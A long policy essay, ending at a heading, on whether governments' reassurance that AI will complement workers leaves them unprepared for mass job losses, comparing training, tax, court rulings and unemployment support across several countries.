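Governments give training more weight in their AI announcements than in their total spending. American unemployment benefits cost more than ten times as much as the three training programmes, because the law makes benefit spending rise with the number of claimants, while Congress sets a fixed training budget each year. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for training, says that funding for the Labor Department's workforce programmes has fallen by nearly half in 25 years, after inflation.

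The preference is also much older than generative AI, so it did not originate in claims that the technology would complement workers. After the 1962 training act, Congress passed new training laws in 1973, 1982, 1998 and 2014. Britain announced a National Retraining Scheme in 2017, partly in response to automation, and merged it into a broader fund in 2020, before it had reached many people.

People can favour training without expecting AI to augment workers. Stanford University's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) reports on a panel where the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who now runs RAISE US, all recommended better training. Sunak said that, on a conservative estimate, AI would have twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution in half the time. Raimondo feared that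 American democracy might not cope with the disruption. Hanna, Park and Song (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled By Trump's Plan To 'Upskill' Workers*, point out that Democrats, unions and technology companies tell much the same story about reskilling as the Trump administration.

Training has political advantages that have little to do with forecasts of job losses. Employers like it, it sounds hopeful, and ministers can announce large numbers of trainees. A short online course also costs very little per person, while a year of Universal Credit costs at least £5,000. A minister who expected mass displacement might still choose training if the Treasury refused to pay for anything else.

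The complementarity claim probably has more influence on the kind of training governments buy. The American literacy framework encourages people to combine AI with human judgement and communication, and one commentator told GovCIO Media that its message was that humans would remain the valuable part. If officials expected many clerks to lose their jobs, they would have a stronger case for funding fewer short courses and more nursing degrees. Even here, the evidence is mixed. Enterprise Nation reports that Kendall promoted the British courses in January while saying the government should help people through the job disruption AI would bring.

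Hertel-Fernandez (2026) argues in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that the American safety net for people out of work has weakened since the middle of the twentieth century. Claims about AI may now give politicians a reason to put off strengthening it.

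## The case for committing to complementarity

A government could have good reasons to promise that AI will complement workers even if it is unsure it will. Taxes, public purchasing and labour law all affect how firms use AI, so a government that commits to complementarity might make it more likely. Exaggerated warnings could drive people away from occupations that still need them, and a frightened public might reject useful technology. Influence over firms is the strongest of these reasons, but it applies only if the government backs its promise with policy.

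### Uses of AI that help workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills more valuable. This standard is stricter than the usual official claim. Two of their three hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance show the difference. One guides the user through every step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could maintain a plane. The other suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who still needs experience to use the advice. A minister could say that either tool helps people do their jobs, but the step-by-step guide would make a mechanic's training nearly worthless.

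Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is often better suited to assisting people than to replacing them, because an assistant can be useful without being reliable, while a system that works alone has to be right nearly every time. But this argument gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. It is a better reason to try to steer the technology toward helping workers than to predict that AI will keep complementing them.

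Left alone, firms may automate too much. Suppose a claims adjuster earns $30 an hour at a very profitable insurer and could earn $25 elsewhere, and software could do the same work for $27. The insurer saves $3 an hour by switching, but the adjuster loses $5, so together they are $2 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also think AI companies neglect tools for workers because their businesses are built around automation and many of their researchers want to build machines that outperform people at everything.

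Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, work out when a government should discourage a technology that raises total output. If it can move money between people at no cost, it never should. It should choose the most productive technology and share out the gains. If it cannot move money at all, it should choose the technology for which

Σ θᵢ × uᵢ′ × (change in person *i*'s earnings) = 0

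where θᵢ is the weight that the government gives to person *i*, uᵢ′ is how much an extra dollar is worth to that person, and the change in earnings comes from a small change in the technology.

For example, a new technology might raise owners' incomes by $25 and cut wages by $15, so total income rises by $10. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to workers as to owners, the weighted change is 25 − (2 × 15) = −5, and a government that cannot redistribute should discourage the technology. If the government can tax owners and get 80 cents of each dollar to workers, a tax of $18.75 would replace the lost wages and leave owners $6.25 better off. If only 50 cents of each dollar reaches workers, the tax would have to be $30, more than the owners gained.

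In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering is therefore worth more where the safety net works badly. By that logic, the United States has more reason to steer than a country with generous benefits, and also more to lose if steering fails. They also find that as technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a certain point its benefits shrink and governments should rely more on redistribution. A commitment to complementarity is thus least able to replace a safety net when labour has lost much of its value, which is the case that worries people most.

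### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible responses to AI's effects on work into four groups.

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow automation to buy time | Illinois laws against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals |
| Steers | Influence what employers and workers choose | Public purchasing, and New York bills to tax firms that replace workers or deny them subsidies |
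| Buffers | Reduce the harm from lost work | Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and a right to retraining |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work or who owns the gains | A shorter working week and public wealth funds |

A government that meant to keep its promise would mainly use brakes and steers, with buffers for the people they failed to protect. Most official programmes so far consist of training, which Brookings counts as a buffer.

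The laws that now limit automation cover few jobs. Several American states have followed California in requiring human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. These laws mostly aim to protect patients and consumers. They could also preserve some jobs, but an insurer might need only a few people to review thousands of decisions.

Governments can steer technology best where they are the customer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that public insurance pays for 43 percent of American health care, and that governments fund 92 percent of school spending. In 2009, Congress began using payments and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Public insurers could also pay for more care from nurse practitioners who use AI, which would let them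 take on work that now needs a doctor. The hospital example shows that governments can speed up the adoption of a technology they have chosen, but not that they can predict its effect on jobs.

Research grants give governments less influence. The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, equal to about 1.5 percent of the $194 billion of venture capital that Kendall says went into American AI last year. Even so, grants could matter in neglected areas, such as how to design AI that improves a person's decisions. Some current combinations of people and AI do worse than either alone.

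Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have a say in how employers use AI. That would be hard to arrange through American unions, because fewer than 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to one, and Brookings found that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

### How taxes can favour automation

Taxes can lead a firm to automate a task that a person could do for the same cost. Suppose a clerk would process a firm's invoices for $39,000 a year. The firm could instead buy $100,000 of software, which loses $33,000 in value each year and must earn investors 6 percent, or $6,000, after tax. Without taxes, the software would also cost $39,000 a year.

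American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages, which adds $2,984 to the cost of the clerk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), taxes took 20.2 percent of the return on a company's investment in ready-made software before the tax law of July 2025, and 1.8 percent afterwards. To leave investors with $6,000, the software had to earn $7,519 under the old rules (6,000 / (1 − 0.202)) and has to earn $6,110 under the new ones (6,000 / (1 − 0.018)).

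| | Clerk | Software, old rules | Software, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without tax | $39,000 | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| Tax | $2,984 | $1,519 | $110 |
| Cost to the firm | $41,984 | $40,519 | $39,110 |

The firm buys the software under either set of rules, and the 2025 law nearly doubles what it saves by doing so.

*The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that workers bear most of the payroll tax through lower wages. If clerks' pay had already fallen until each cost $39,000 including the tax, a clerk would be slightly cheaper than the software. The result therefore depends on who bears the tax, and pay cannot always fall, for example where a minimum wage or a union contract sets it. Michel also notes that firms have always been able to deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so letting them do the same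 with software is equal treatment.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that moving to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise American employment by about 4 percent. It puts the tax rate on labour at about 25 percent and the recent rate on equipment and software at about 5 percent. Michel says the 5 percent figure comes largely from mishandling the timing of deductions. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 changes to raise business investment by only about 1.4 percent. Taxes can change the outcome when the costs are close, but equal tax treatment would not save the clerk's job if AI did the work for a tenth of the price.

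The 2025 law is also a test of whether the White House treats complementarity as a goal. The old rules taxed a company's spending on its own workers' skills at an effective rate of 1.9 percent, lower than the rate on ready-made software. Now both face 1.8 percent. President Trump signed the law less than three weeks before his administration promised that AI would complement Americans' work. Equal rates are defensible, but the change removed an incentive to invest in workers rather than software.

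A tax on automation might be needed only temporarily. In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) found that, in their model, it is best to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labour force, and to stop once those workers retire.

### Chinese rulings on dismissals

Chinese courts have come closer to a legal limit on replacing workers with AI than any of the official promises have. In April 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published a ruling in favour of Zhou, a quality-assurance supervisor who checked the output of AI language models until the models took over the work. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that his employer offered him another post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused.

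Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to fulfil. Official guidelines in Beijing limit this to events that firms cannot foresee or control, such as natural disasters (Chen and Qin, *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*). The Hangzhou court held that adopting AI is a business choice, and that the pay cut made the new post an unreasonable offer. In a separate statement, the court added that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress (Fortune, 2026). An arbitration panel in Beijing had already ruled the same way for a man who collected map data. In June, a court in Guangzhou published a similar ruling for a graphic designer (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026).

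The rulings are narrower than a ban on replacing workers with AI. They apply an existing labour law, and Chinese courts do not have to follow published cases of this kind. The same law allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation if a firm still has too many staff after changing their contracts. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for clearer rules* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's cabinet is working on comprehensive legislation.

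An employer can also still save money by dismissing a worker. Zhou's employer had offered him 311,695 yuan, about a year's salary. Even if it had to pay twice that, it would recover the money in about two years by no longer paying his salary, or somewhat later after covering the cost of the AI. The designer in Guangzhou won 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of the 41,000 he had already received.

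The rulings do not help people who are never hired, and by making dismissal more expensive they might make firms more cautious about hiring. Nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find a job in June. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

### Rivalry between firms and countries

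Friedman also argues that a government that wants its firms to dominate AI can hardly complain when they use it to replace people. The British and American governments, which want fast adoption, face the same problem. If one insurer has to keep all its claims handlers while a foreign rival replaces its own with AI, it may lose customers, and the handlers may lose their jobs anyway. Michel expects that taxes on AI would push its development abroad.

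This objection is much weaker for schools, hospitals and public offices, which do not compete with foreign rivals in the same way. Governments could steer AI there without waiting for an international agreement. But many of the clerical jobs that look most vulnerable are in private firms, where steering is harder.

Some critics doubt that officials could choose the right tools. The economist Joshua Gans complains that nobody seems to know what "pro-worker AI" means. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for the federal government to plan. The critics have a point, because even a tool that helps workers can let fewer of them do the same work, as in the call centre. Unlike grants for particular products, a lower tax on hiring avoids this problem because officials would not have to pick tools.

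### The costs of alarm

Wrongly predicting mass job losses can do damage. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training and careers in essential occupations could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is near. Students will not spend years learning a skill that seems to have no future, and employers will not teach it.

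Price's example is COBOL, an old programming language that many government computer systems still use. Few introductory courses teach it, because people have considered it obsolete for decades. Early in the pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. The example shows that writing off a skill too early can weaken systems that displaced workers rely on, though the parallel is loose because nobody abandoned COBOL out of fear of AI.

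Radiology provides more direct evidence. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them, advice that Price calls premature. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students in a study published in 2019. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice ruled it out because of anxiety about AI, though these were stated preferences, not final careers. Something similar may be happening in computing, where 62 percent of departments responding to a 2025 Computing Research Association survey reported falling undergraduate enrolment, though a weak job market for programmers could explain that without any exaggerated fear.

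Warnings can also make people prepare. Philipp Lergetporer and colleagues told randomly chosen German workers how easily machines could automate their occupations. Workers had generally underestimated the risk. Among those in highly automatable jobs, the information raised willingness to take further training by about five percentage points. People who say they would train may not do it, but the result is evidence against the idea that frightening information simply paralyses people.

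It is less clear how much fear of AI affects spending. People do cut back when they expect financial trouble. Nathaniel Hendren found that American households cut food spending by about 3 percent in the year before a job loss. A general warning about AI would probably affect each household less but would reach far more of them.

People who use AI also fear it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 42 percent of American workers who used AI at work thought it would reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who did not. People in exposed jobs are more likely to use AI, so using it may not have caused the worry. But the figures give little support to Sonderling's hope that AI literacy will calm people.

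AI companies can also benefit from alarm about their products replacing workers. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, suggests that talk of general AI may partly reflect companies' commercial motives, and argues that such stories shape policy. A company whose product seems able to replace a $60,000 employee can charge more than one whose product saves that employee an hour a week. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, reports that experts think the job market has turned out far better than AI executives forecast. These are reasons to check the executives' predictions against independent evidence, though self-serving predictions can still come true. AI companies also have a motive to reassure people, since alarm invites regulation.

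A labour ministry can accept these arguments and still plan for rapid automation, without telling medical students to avoid radiology. Price advises leaders to choose policies that leave people less at risk if forecasts prove wrong. That advice applies equally to ministries that expect augmentation and those that expect mass automation.

### Whether reassurance keeps public support

Ministers may think that people will accept AI only if they believe it will not take their jobs. Experiments give this some support. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, a 2022 study of workers in Spain, Aina Gallego and colleagues found that those who worried about technology were hardly more likely to want better benefits, but wanted the government to slow technological change. A minister who thinks AI will do more good than harm could reasonably fear that alarm would lead people to demand slower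 change rather than better benefits.

Governments may not prepare better for automation if officials are more candid about its risks. In three experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not detectably change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. This weakens one argument against complementarity claims, that voters would demand better preparation if officials stopped reassuring them. But the experiments took place before ChatGPT, when the threat was more abstract, and civil servants can write a contingency plan without public demand.

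Reassurance has not convinced most Americans. Brookings averages several polls and finds that about three-quarters of adults fear job losses from AI. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 64 percent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5 percent expected more. Among AI experts, 39 percent expected fewer. Polls like these cannot rule out that fear would have been even higher without official optimism. But because most adults are already worried, a government that avoids preparing so as not to alarm people prevents little alarm.

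A government may also lose trust if its promise of complementarity fails. That trust is already low, since Pew found that 62 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The trade shock with China offers a partial precedent. Politicians had said that trade with China would not send jobs abroad, and a later study by Autor and colleagues found that the districts that lost most to Chinese imports turned away from moderate politicians. The study measured the effect of import competition and cannot separate it from anger at a broken promise.

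Ministers could reduce this risk by promising what they control. They can promise to change the taxes that favour replacing a payroll clerk with AI, and to support the clerk if that happens anyway, but they cannot guarantee that it never will. They could keep these promises even if jobs were lost, but might break them by paying benefits late.

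## Other causes of unreadiness, and countries that reassure and still prepare

A government can claim that AI will complement workers and be unprepared for rapid automation without one having caused the other. Politicians may get little credit for preparing for any kind of disaster. Money is short, experts disagree, and responsibility is often divided. Denmark and Germany support unemployed people much more strongly than the United States or Britain do, although Danish and German leaders have also been optimistic about technology and jobs.

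### Whether voters reward preparation

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated how federal disaster spending in the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party. They used data from 3,141 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated the effect of relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, separately from that of preparedness, such as flood defences, and allowed for each county's usual leanings, the national result and recent disaster damage.

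Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 spent. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect on votes, and neither did spending on preparedness.

Yet preparedness saved more than it cost. A 1 percent increase in spending, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by an estimated $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later years, Healy and Malhotra put the benefit at about $15 per dollar. These figures are rough, since the margin of error on the $7.37 runs from under $2 to about $13. Even so, the government spent nearly 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

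If voters treat job losses in the same way, a minister who sends money to laid-off clerks will get more credit than one who replaced the benefit agency's computers five years earlier. That would discourage ministers from preparing even if they expected mass job losses.

Later studies suggest that voters are less short-sighted than this. *Ready When the Big One Comes* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans. People who had lived through a disaster supported preparedness no more than others did, but information about its costs and effectiveness changed people's support. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) asked 2,932 Americans whether prevention or relief should come first, and 69 percent chose prevention while 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or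 the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

People may be more far-sighted in surveys than at the polls, but voters also approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Gilens and colleagues think publicity is the more likely explanation. Their respondents knew what each governor had spent, while real voters hear about relief on the news but seldom about flood defences. Politicians may also misread the public. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that people were as interested in preparedness as in relief, but state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief.

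If publicity is what matters, complementarity claims could do harm apart from any effect on forecasts. To get credit for preparing for mass job losses, a minister would have to talk about it, which is awkward after telling voters there will be none. This is a guess, because all of these studies are about floods, storms and disease, which everyone agrees will happen again.

### Money, disagreement and divided responsibility

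TUAC's *Time to activate labour market policies* (2025), from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that member countries spent an average of 0.41 percent of GDP on active programmes in 2023. These programmes help people find or prepare for work, for example through job search support, training and hiring subsidies. Training for unemployed people received about a quarter of the money, and spending on it has been falling for years as a share of GDP in many countries, with the steepest cuts in Sweden, Germany and New Zealand. In the OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits*, governments also describe recent efforts to save money on benefits. Ageing populations strain these budgets regardless of what ministers say about AI.

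Disagreement among experts excuses some gaps in preparation more than others. Suppose a department could spend £5 million on a tested plan that would save £500 million in a severe shock, or £100 million on spare staff and computers that would save £1 billion. The plan is worth buying if the chance of a shock is above 1 percent, and the spare capacity if it is above 10 percent. An expert who puts the chance at 3 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent should both want the plan, but only the second should want the spare capacity.

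Divided responsibility also slows governments down. WAPES's *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026) reports on a survey of 78 employment services in 75 countries. Only 38 percent of the countries had a service that provided both income support and the full range of programmes for jobseekers. In the United States, states pay unemployment benefits under their own rules, while Congress sets most of the training budget. In Britain, the scientists who wrote the AI scenarios, the department that pays benefits and the Treasury answer to different ministers. But Denmark divides the work too, between municipalities and insurance funds, so good funding can make up for a complicated structure.

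### When unreadiness comes first

The causation could also run the other way, because a minister without a plan has good reason to avoid questions about one.

The largest gaps in income support are older than official optimism about AI, so that optimism cannot have caused them. OECD's *Benefit Reforms for Inclusive Societies in the United States* reports that only 11 percent of American jobseekers received unemployment benefits in 2016, compared with about 30 percent in Britain and around 60 percent or more in Germany. Euronews' *This country has the worst unemployment benefits in northern Europe* (2023) cites a Scottish National Party analysis of OECD data, which found that British benefits replaced 20 percent of former income in 2001 and 17 percent in 2022.

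A well-prepared government might also reassure people, with better reason, because it can promise to look after anyone who loses a job. Reassurance alone is therefore weak evidence of how ready a state is.

### Denmark, Germany and Singapore

Denmark makes it fairly easy to dismiss workers but supports them well afterwards. Workers can join a state-subsidised unemployment insurance fund. After a year's membership and enough earnings, a member who loses a job can receive up to 90 percent of former pay for two years, below a ceiling of about 21,000 kroner a month in 2025. In return, claimants must look for work and take part in training or work placements. Because of the ceiling, benefits replace much less of a lawyer's pay than a shop assistant's. Someone who earned 60,000 kroner a month would get about a third of that.

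Danish leaders built this system long before generative AI and have been positive about technology. From 2017 to 2019, the prime minister chaired a Disruption Council on the future of work, which was broadly optimistic that new technology would make Denmark richer without leaving it short of jobs. But the OECD's *Reforms of Active Labour Market Policies to Meet Evolving Labour Market Needs* (2026) says that Denmark's employment services have historically been the most expensive in the OECD, and that reforms in 2026 and 2027 aim to cut their cost. Municipalities will no longer have to run job centres, and insurance funds and private firms will have a larger role. These reforms could make Denmark less ready for automation even if its ministers keep saying the same things about AI.

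Germany's best-known measure is short-time work, or *Kurzarbeit*. A firm short of orders cuts hours instead of staff, and the Federal Employment Agency replaces 60 percent of the take-home pay workers lose, or 67 percent for parents. About six million people were on the scheme in April 2020. The agency entered the pandemic with reserves of about €26 billion, so it could start paying at once.

Short-time work suits a recession better than automation, because the law requires the shortage of work to be temporary. If an insurer has permanently switched to AI for handling claims, paying to keep the handlers on only delays their dismissal. In April 2024, Germany added an allowance for workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change, which replaces the same share of lost pay as short-time work while they train for other work with the same employer. Hubertus Heil, the labour minister who introduced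 it, often told Germans that they would not run out of work but that the work would be different. His ministry prepared for at least moderate displacement while he reassured the public. But the allowance depends on the employer having other work to offer.

Singapore resisted unemployment benefits for decades because its leaders feared weakening the incentive to work. In April 2025 it began paying up to S$6,000 over six months to people who had lost their jobs involuntarily, had earned no more than S$5,000 a month and were looking for work. The payments start at S$1,500 a month and fall to S$750. Someone who had earned S$4,000 a month would get a quarter of their former pay over the six months.

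Singapore offers much more to people who train. Citizens aged 40 and over who study full-time can receive half their former pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for as long as two years. The same worker could receive S$48,000, eight times the jobseeker payment. Ministers say fairly openly that AI will displace some workers, and promise to help them into new jobs. But most of the money is only for people who train, so the system would work best if other occupations kept hiring.

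### How the United States and Britain compare

The 2022 spending figures below are OECD data from *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a statistical handbook from the Japanese research institute JILPT. The maximum benefit durations are from the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. workers get fewer months of unemployment benefits*, and the replacement rates are from a Scottish National Party analysis reported by The Independent. Singapore is not an OECD member.

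| | Denmark | Germany | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment services and training, % of GDP, 2022 | 0.56 | 0.45 | No figure | 0.05 |
| Income support for people out of work, % of GDP, 2022 | 0.59 | 0.78 | No figure | 0.11 |
| Longest unemployment insurance, 2019 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 5.9 months |
| Former income replaced after two months | 78% | 66% | 17% | No figure |

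Denmark spends 1.51 percent of GDP on active programmes, nearly three times Germany's 0.53 percent, but this total exaggerates how much it spends on people like displaced office workers. More than half of it pays for rehabilitation and for sheltered or supported jobs, mostly for people with disabilities or poor health. On employment services and training alone, Denmark spends only a slightly larger share of GDP than Germany, and both spend at least nine times the share that the United States does. Unemployment was between 3 and 5 percent in all three countries that year, so a difference in the number of claimants does not explain the gap.

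Recent British spending is harder to compare because the European series in IZ Bratislava's *Public expenditure on labour market policies as % of GDP*, which is reproduced from another source, has no British figure after 2011. OECD social spending data in an older edition of the Japanese handbook, JILPT's *データブック国際労働比較2023* (2023), show active programmes at 0.2 percent of GDP in Britain, 0.1 percent in the United States and 0.6 percent in Germany.

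Estimates of Britain's replacement rate depend heavily on whom researchers measure, but these three are all well below average. The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts the rate at 12 percent for a single homeowner, compared with an OECD average of 55 percent, according to Health & Protection. Resolution Foundation's *From safety net to springboard* gives a higher figure, 40 percent for a single person on the average wage, because it includes help with housing costs. OECD's *Income support for jobseekers* (2023) averages several types of low-earning family and puts Britain's rate at close to 50 percent, against 74 percent across the countries it covers.

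The same OECD brief describes American benefits as comparatively low at every level of earnings. Support drops further when insurance runs out, with other assistance for a single American coming to less than 20 percent of median household income, according to the OECD.

These differences affect how much income families lose after a job loss. According to the University of Oxford's *UK families lose nearly fifth income after job loss, Oxford research shows* (2025), the loss is nearly a fifth in the UK, 11 percent in Germany, and 1 to 3 percent in Denmark.

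### Four combinations of message and readiness

The table sorts governments and politicians by what they say about AI and jobs, and by how well their country supports people who lose work.

| | Stronger support | Weaker support |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly reassure | Denmark, Germany | The White House, British ministers |
| Openly warn | Singapore, in part | Members of the US Congress who sponsor AI jobs bills |

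Some of these placements are debatable. Singapore's income support is modest, and its ministers reassure people as well as warning them. British ministers have been more careful than American ones. The table covers only money and delivery. Britain would look better if it also covered plans and data, because Britain has published severe scenarios and has fast payroll figures.

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a staff report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. Congress has still passed none of the bills on AI layoffs, labour data and longer benefits. Sanders and the bills' sponsors do not control Congress, so this is weaker evidence than a case where the warning came from a government with the votes to act. But it shows that candid warnings do not ensure preparation. Congress also trimmed President Kennedy's training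 bill despite his candour.

### What the IMF's index measures

The best-known published ranking of readiness for AI, the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), mostly measures how easily a country could adopt AI, so it is not a better way to judge readiness for rapid automation than a table like this. The index scores 174 economies from 0 to 1. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) introduced it with a warning that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs in advanced economies.

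The method note, IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists four parts, each worth a quarter of the score.

| Part | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Ten, including internet users, broadband, telephone lines, secure servers, reliable post and online public services |
| Human capital and labour market policies | Eleven: six on education and digital skills, two on how firms set pay, and one each on labour mobility, active labour market policies and social protection |
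| Innovation and economic integration | Six: research spending, AI-related research and patents, credit, tariffs, other trade barriers, and free movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | Two: how well the law adapts to digital business, and how effective and accountable the government is |

Only two of these 29 indicators, active labour market policies and social protection, directly concern what happens to people who lose their jobs. Labour mobility and effective government would also help, but less directly. The IMF averages the indicators within each part, so these two make up 2/11 of a quarter of the score, or 4.5 percent. A country with the worst result in the world on both could still score 0.95. The number of fixed telephone lines counts for slightly more than social protection.

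Even these two indicators are crude. The one for active policies is based on a survey of perceptions, not on spending or results. The one for social protection measures the share of people covered by at least one scheme but not how much they receive, so a low flat benefit could count for as much as a generous one.

This explains how Denmark can score 0.78 and the United States 0.77 when their support for unemployed people is so different. *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, published by the Indian government site IndiaAI, reports those two scores. Singapore scores 0.80. The IMF acknowledges these limits in its note, saying that the index is about adoption and that people should not use it for ranking, though IndiaAI reported India's rank as 72nd. A minister who cited a high score as proof that workers were safe would be misusing the index.

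### What the comparison can prove, and a better test

Denmark and Germany suggest that a country can offer reassurance and still have good support for displaced workers. The American bills suggest that a country can also be unprepared without such reassurance, since it can receive plenty of warnings and still do little. Britain's pandemic planning also suggests this, because experts underestimated the danger even though no minister had ruled it out.

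Complementarity claims could still make a government somewhat less ready than it would otherwise be. Five countries are too few to tell, and they differ in wealth, size, union strength and much else. Their officials' reassurances also differ, since Heil's statement that the work would change is much milder than Vance's promise that AI would never replace people.

Denmark and Germany inherited most of their systems from earlier generations, so the strength of those systems is poor evidence about whether today's optimism discourages new preparation. The German training allowance of 2024 is better evidence because the minister who created it also reassured people, but it is only one example.

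A better test would follow many governments over time and look for changes in what they say. Researchers could classify official statements month by month as forecasts, goals or reassurances, and record when each government published a severe scenario, requested money or hired staff. They would then compare governments that dropped the complementarity claim with similar ones that kept it. If the first group raised spending on preparation from £4 to £7 per worker, and the second from £4 to £6, dropping the claim could explain at most £1 of the first group's £3 increase.

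New evidence of job losses could still distort the result by changing both the message and the budget. Studying changes in the message that happened for unrelated reasons, such as a minister leaving because of a scandal, would help. Researchers could also check spending on other risks, such as floods. If a government that kept saying AI complements workers cut its flood planning as sharply as its planning for job losses, a shortage of money would be a more likely cause than the claim.

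Britain may soon provide a case. Burnham and his colleagues began to speak about AI with much more urgency in late 2026, and the next Spending Review will show whether they also fund preparations. Dated internal papers would help to establish whether the planning or the change in tone came first. If officials had already written a severe scenario, their planning may have led ministers to speak more candidly.

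## Contingency plans for a government that expects augmentation

A government can expect AI to augment workers and still plan for the chance that it won't. Wiltshire and Chang of the Grattan Institute, a think tank, recommend this for Australia in *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*. They judge that AI is more likely to augment workers than to replace them at scale, at least in the near term, but they still want officials to analyse scenarios and plan for mass displacement.

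Anthropic takes a similar position. Fortune (2026) reports that its economist saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market by July, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.2 percent. A month earlier, the company had published proposals for dealing with unemployment higher than any on record.

### When preparing is worth the cost

A government should prepare if

p × (loss if unprepared − loss if prepared) > cost of preparing

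where p is the chance of rapid automation. Suppose rapid automation would do $300 billion of harm to an unprepared country and $200 billion to a prepared one, and that preparing costs $1 billion. The plan reduces the loss by $100 billion, so it breaks even when p is 1 percent (1 / 100).

These figures are illustrative, but a saving of $100 billion is plausible for a large country. If 8.5 million Americans lost their jobs, getting each of them back to work at median pay about ten weeks sooner would save that much. This calculation doesn't count benefit payments as a loss, because they move money from one group to another.

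A government that is 95 percent sure of augmentation leaves a 5 percent chance of other outcomes. These include rapid automation and slow displacement, which leaves time to respond without a plan. If rapid automation makes up the full 5 percent, the plan saves $5 billion on average and is clearly worth buying. If it makes up only a fifth of that, p is 1 percent and the plan just breaks even.

Whether a plan is worth buying also depends on its upkeep. A 5 percent chance over ten years is about 0.5 percent a year, so a plan that cost $1 billion every year would save only $0.5 billion a year on average, and the government should not buy it. A plan that cost $1 billion to set up and $100 million a year to maintain would cost $2 billion over the decade and save $5 billion on average.

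Some preparations are worth paying for even if rapid automation never comes. Suppose better computer systems for administering benefits would save $4 billion in an ordinary recession, and there is a 50 percent chance of one within ten years. The expected saving from that alone is $2 billion. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) compare four AI scenarios for the US budget in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, they favour "no regret" policies, including a limited, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance. That example is doubtful unless the new version no longer requires workers to prove why they lost their jobs.

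### The political cost of being seen to plan

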